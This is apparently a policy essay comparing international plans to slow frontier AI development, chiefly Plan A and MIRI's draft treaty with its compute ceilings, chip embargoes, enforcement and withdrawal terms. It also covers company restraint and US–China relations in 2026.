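The remaining 1.5% could be enough for a large training run. According to Epoch AI's figures, China had computing power equivalent to roughly 2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. 1.5% of that is equivalent to 30,000 chips, more than the 20,000 needed for a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. A secret project could also use published research, so it would lose little time rediscovering methods. But it would have far fewer chips for experiments than the open projects, and the plan's success depends heavily on how much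 this disadvantage matters.

Plan A discourages withdrawal through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI computing power. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by a Plan A co-author, favors letting computing power grow while countries cooperate, but preparing in advance to make it easier to control if the deal breaks down.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as its leaders and relative power change. The two sides would also have to trust the initial count of chips, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment, much of which does not exist yet. The objection applies most strongly to a state that believes it is about to pull ahead. The threat to its data centers is meant to deter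 that state, but it works only if the other side would carry it out and risk a war.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote fifteen articles for a treaty, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce it, they propose conservative limits:

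- Training runs above 10^24 operations are illegal.
- Runs above 10^22 need the approval of American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

The ceiling is well below what developers have already reached. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. Scher and colleagues wanted a safety margin, partly because better methods will produce more capable models from a training run of that size.

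The treaty's fifteen articles don't specify how many states must join before it takes effect. In practice it needs at least the United States and China, because they make up its first Executive Council and their inspectors have to approve the larger training runs. No other country could delay its start, whereas any of 44 states can delay the nuclear test ban treaty from taking effect.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how the two governments might reach an agreement. They would first jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. After jointly testing verification methods, they would turn their commitments into a treaty and persuade other states to join.

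Scher and colleagues think the treaty must eventually cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Pressure on non-members

Treaty members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to states outside the treaty. They would need permission to sell those states any other chip made with 28-nanometer or more advanced technology. That category includes the processors in ordinary phones and computers, so the penalty would reach far beyond AI.

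Joining would make it easier to buy AI chips, because sales between members would have a presumption of approval. This gives China a reason to sign, which Amodei's export controls do not. However, the Executive Council would have to agree unanimously to any transfer of chipmaking equipment, so the United States could still block China's purchases of lithography machines.

In a separate post on holdouts, MIRI also proposes offers to poorer countries, including technical assistance and access to members' computing clusters. The founding members would do much of the monitoring in the early years, when it costs most. Members could also ban imports of AI services from outsiders, whose companies might otherwise undercut companies that follow the rules. MIRI acknowledges that researchers might move to countries outside the treaty and that companies there would lobby against joining.

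An embargo cannot take away the chips outsiders already have. Scher and colleagues calculate how long different clusters would need to reach the ceiling, assuming the clusters run at half their rated speed with low-precision arithmetic.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |

A country with a thousand H100s could exceed the ceiling in less than two weeks. MIRI considers it vital that countries with many chips join the treaty, and expects the stock of chips outside it to shrink as they wear out. Because the ceiling is so low, an outsider that exceeded it would probably still be far from superintelligence, and members would have time to react.

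Under the draft treaty, any member may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers, if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Trade restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council come first, except in emergencies. Members agree not to retaliate against a Protective Action, but a non-member has made no such commitment and might have nuclear weapons. The treaty would therefore hinder a weak outsider far more effectively than a strong one.

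### Research and existing models

A compute ceiling limits capability less as methods improve, so the draft also restricts research on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of training models outside monitored facilities. An international body would decide which projects to monitor and which to prohibit. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or help anyone in another country with it.

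Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this because few people do the work. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they work, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A small group with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

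This secrecy would slow outsiders that depend on copying, while Plan A's openness would help them. Secrecy makes more sense if some states stay outside with their own chips, and openness if nearly all chips are supervised and the main worry is what the supervised companies are doing.

Nobody can recall open-weight models, so the draft instead limits further training of any model from before the treaty to 10^23 operations. For a model that took 10^26 operations to train, that is an extra 0.1%. The network that trained Covenant-72B over the internet could do that many operations in 31 hours. Each participant's chips exceeded the limit of 16 H100s, so they would have to be in declared facilities. The draft also counts computers that work together over a network as a single cluster, but inspectors would have trouble finding a cluster of many small machines. Even a legal, unmonitored group of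 16 H100s could reach the limit on further training in 73 days.

The draft is also based on the view that the AI systems of August 2025 could not advance AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about how people used finished models. Cotra's conclusion that AI has at least doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress suggests that current systems can advance it substantially. Scher and colleagues warned that once such models existed, governments would also have to control their use, which would require more intrusive inspections.

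### Leaving the treaty

A state that wanted to leave MIRI's treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain open to attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms would make leaving very unattractive for most countries.

The treaty's enforcement measures are weaker against the United States and China. Surprise inspections need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. The council also needs consensus to rule that a country has broken the treaty. Each government would therefore have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on the threat of acting alone. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons program despite sanctions.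 They suggest that negotiators could add stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters.

Members outside the Executive Council would have little say, because the Council can amend the treaty without their consent. It may admit more states, however, and its members pay the regular budget. Countries with AI ambitions may prefer to build their own models rather than sign. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), which does not propose a cap, argues that "AI bridge powers" could pool their computing power and produce frontier models within a few years, though probably only with much more investment. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. A US–China cap that gave these countries no influence could strengthen the case for such a project.

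### Restraint in 2026

Support for slowing down grew quickly during the year. In the summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. A leader has less to lose from a slowdown that preserves every company's position. That doesn't explain why Altman and Musk would agree, but praising the proposal committed them to very little.

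Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. Both are among the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, so their absence would matter if an agreement relied on cloud companies for enforcement. The accord calls for audits, internal controls and, according to Amodei, steps similar to embedded evaluators, but it sets no capability ceiling and no penalties. Leaving would gain signatories little because the accord barely restricts them, and there is no ceiling at which outsiders could catch up with them.

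Individual companies have gone further than the accord requires. OpenAI paused in September. Anthropic is delaying its next pretraining run and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Lifland's group thinks the 14-day wait matters more than the pretraining delay. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the coming acceleration, it would postpone the automation of AI research by about two weeks and of most white-collar work by about four.

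Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors apparently did not expect these measures to cost the company much. That is encouraging for small steps, but it is little evidence of how investors would react to a ceiling that kept a better product off the market for years.

### How a slowdown looks from outside

Some Chinese commentators interpret American slowdown proposals as containment, and the proposals support that reading. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, and he calls a full pause undesirable partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues list slower Chinese progress as one advantage of regulating American companies. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States would use any time it gained to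 stay ahead.

MIRI's draft and Plan A answer this concern better, since both would bind the United States and let China verify US compliance. MIRI's treaty would also give China a veto. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty, which may make agreement harder to get in Washington than in Beijing.

Official contacts between the US and Chinese governments have been modest. In 2024 they agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. Fears of a catastrophe then put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In September 2026 the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. MIRI's plan includes similar channels well before any limits on training. A hotline can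 keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it does not require either country to limit its AI development.

Publishers of open-weight models have resisted restrictions on release more visibly than they have debated a cap on capability. Several, including Nvidia, signed the July letter against such restrictions. Nvidia also signed the White House accord, although Parekh observed that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Amodei have disagreed about China and open models all year.

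Chinese publishers of open weights have commercial reasons to prefer some proposals to others. If only American companies slowed down, Moonshot and Z.ai would have weaker models to copy but a better chance of catching up and winning customers. Plan A would give them access to their competitors' research in return for inspections. MIRI's treaty would leave their published models in use but prohibit the large training runs needed to replace those models.
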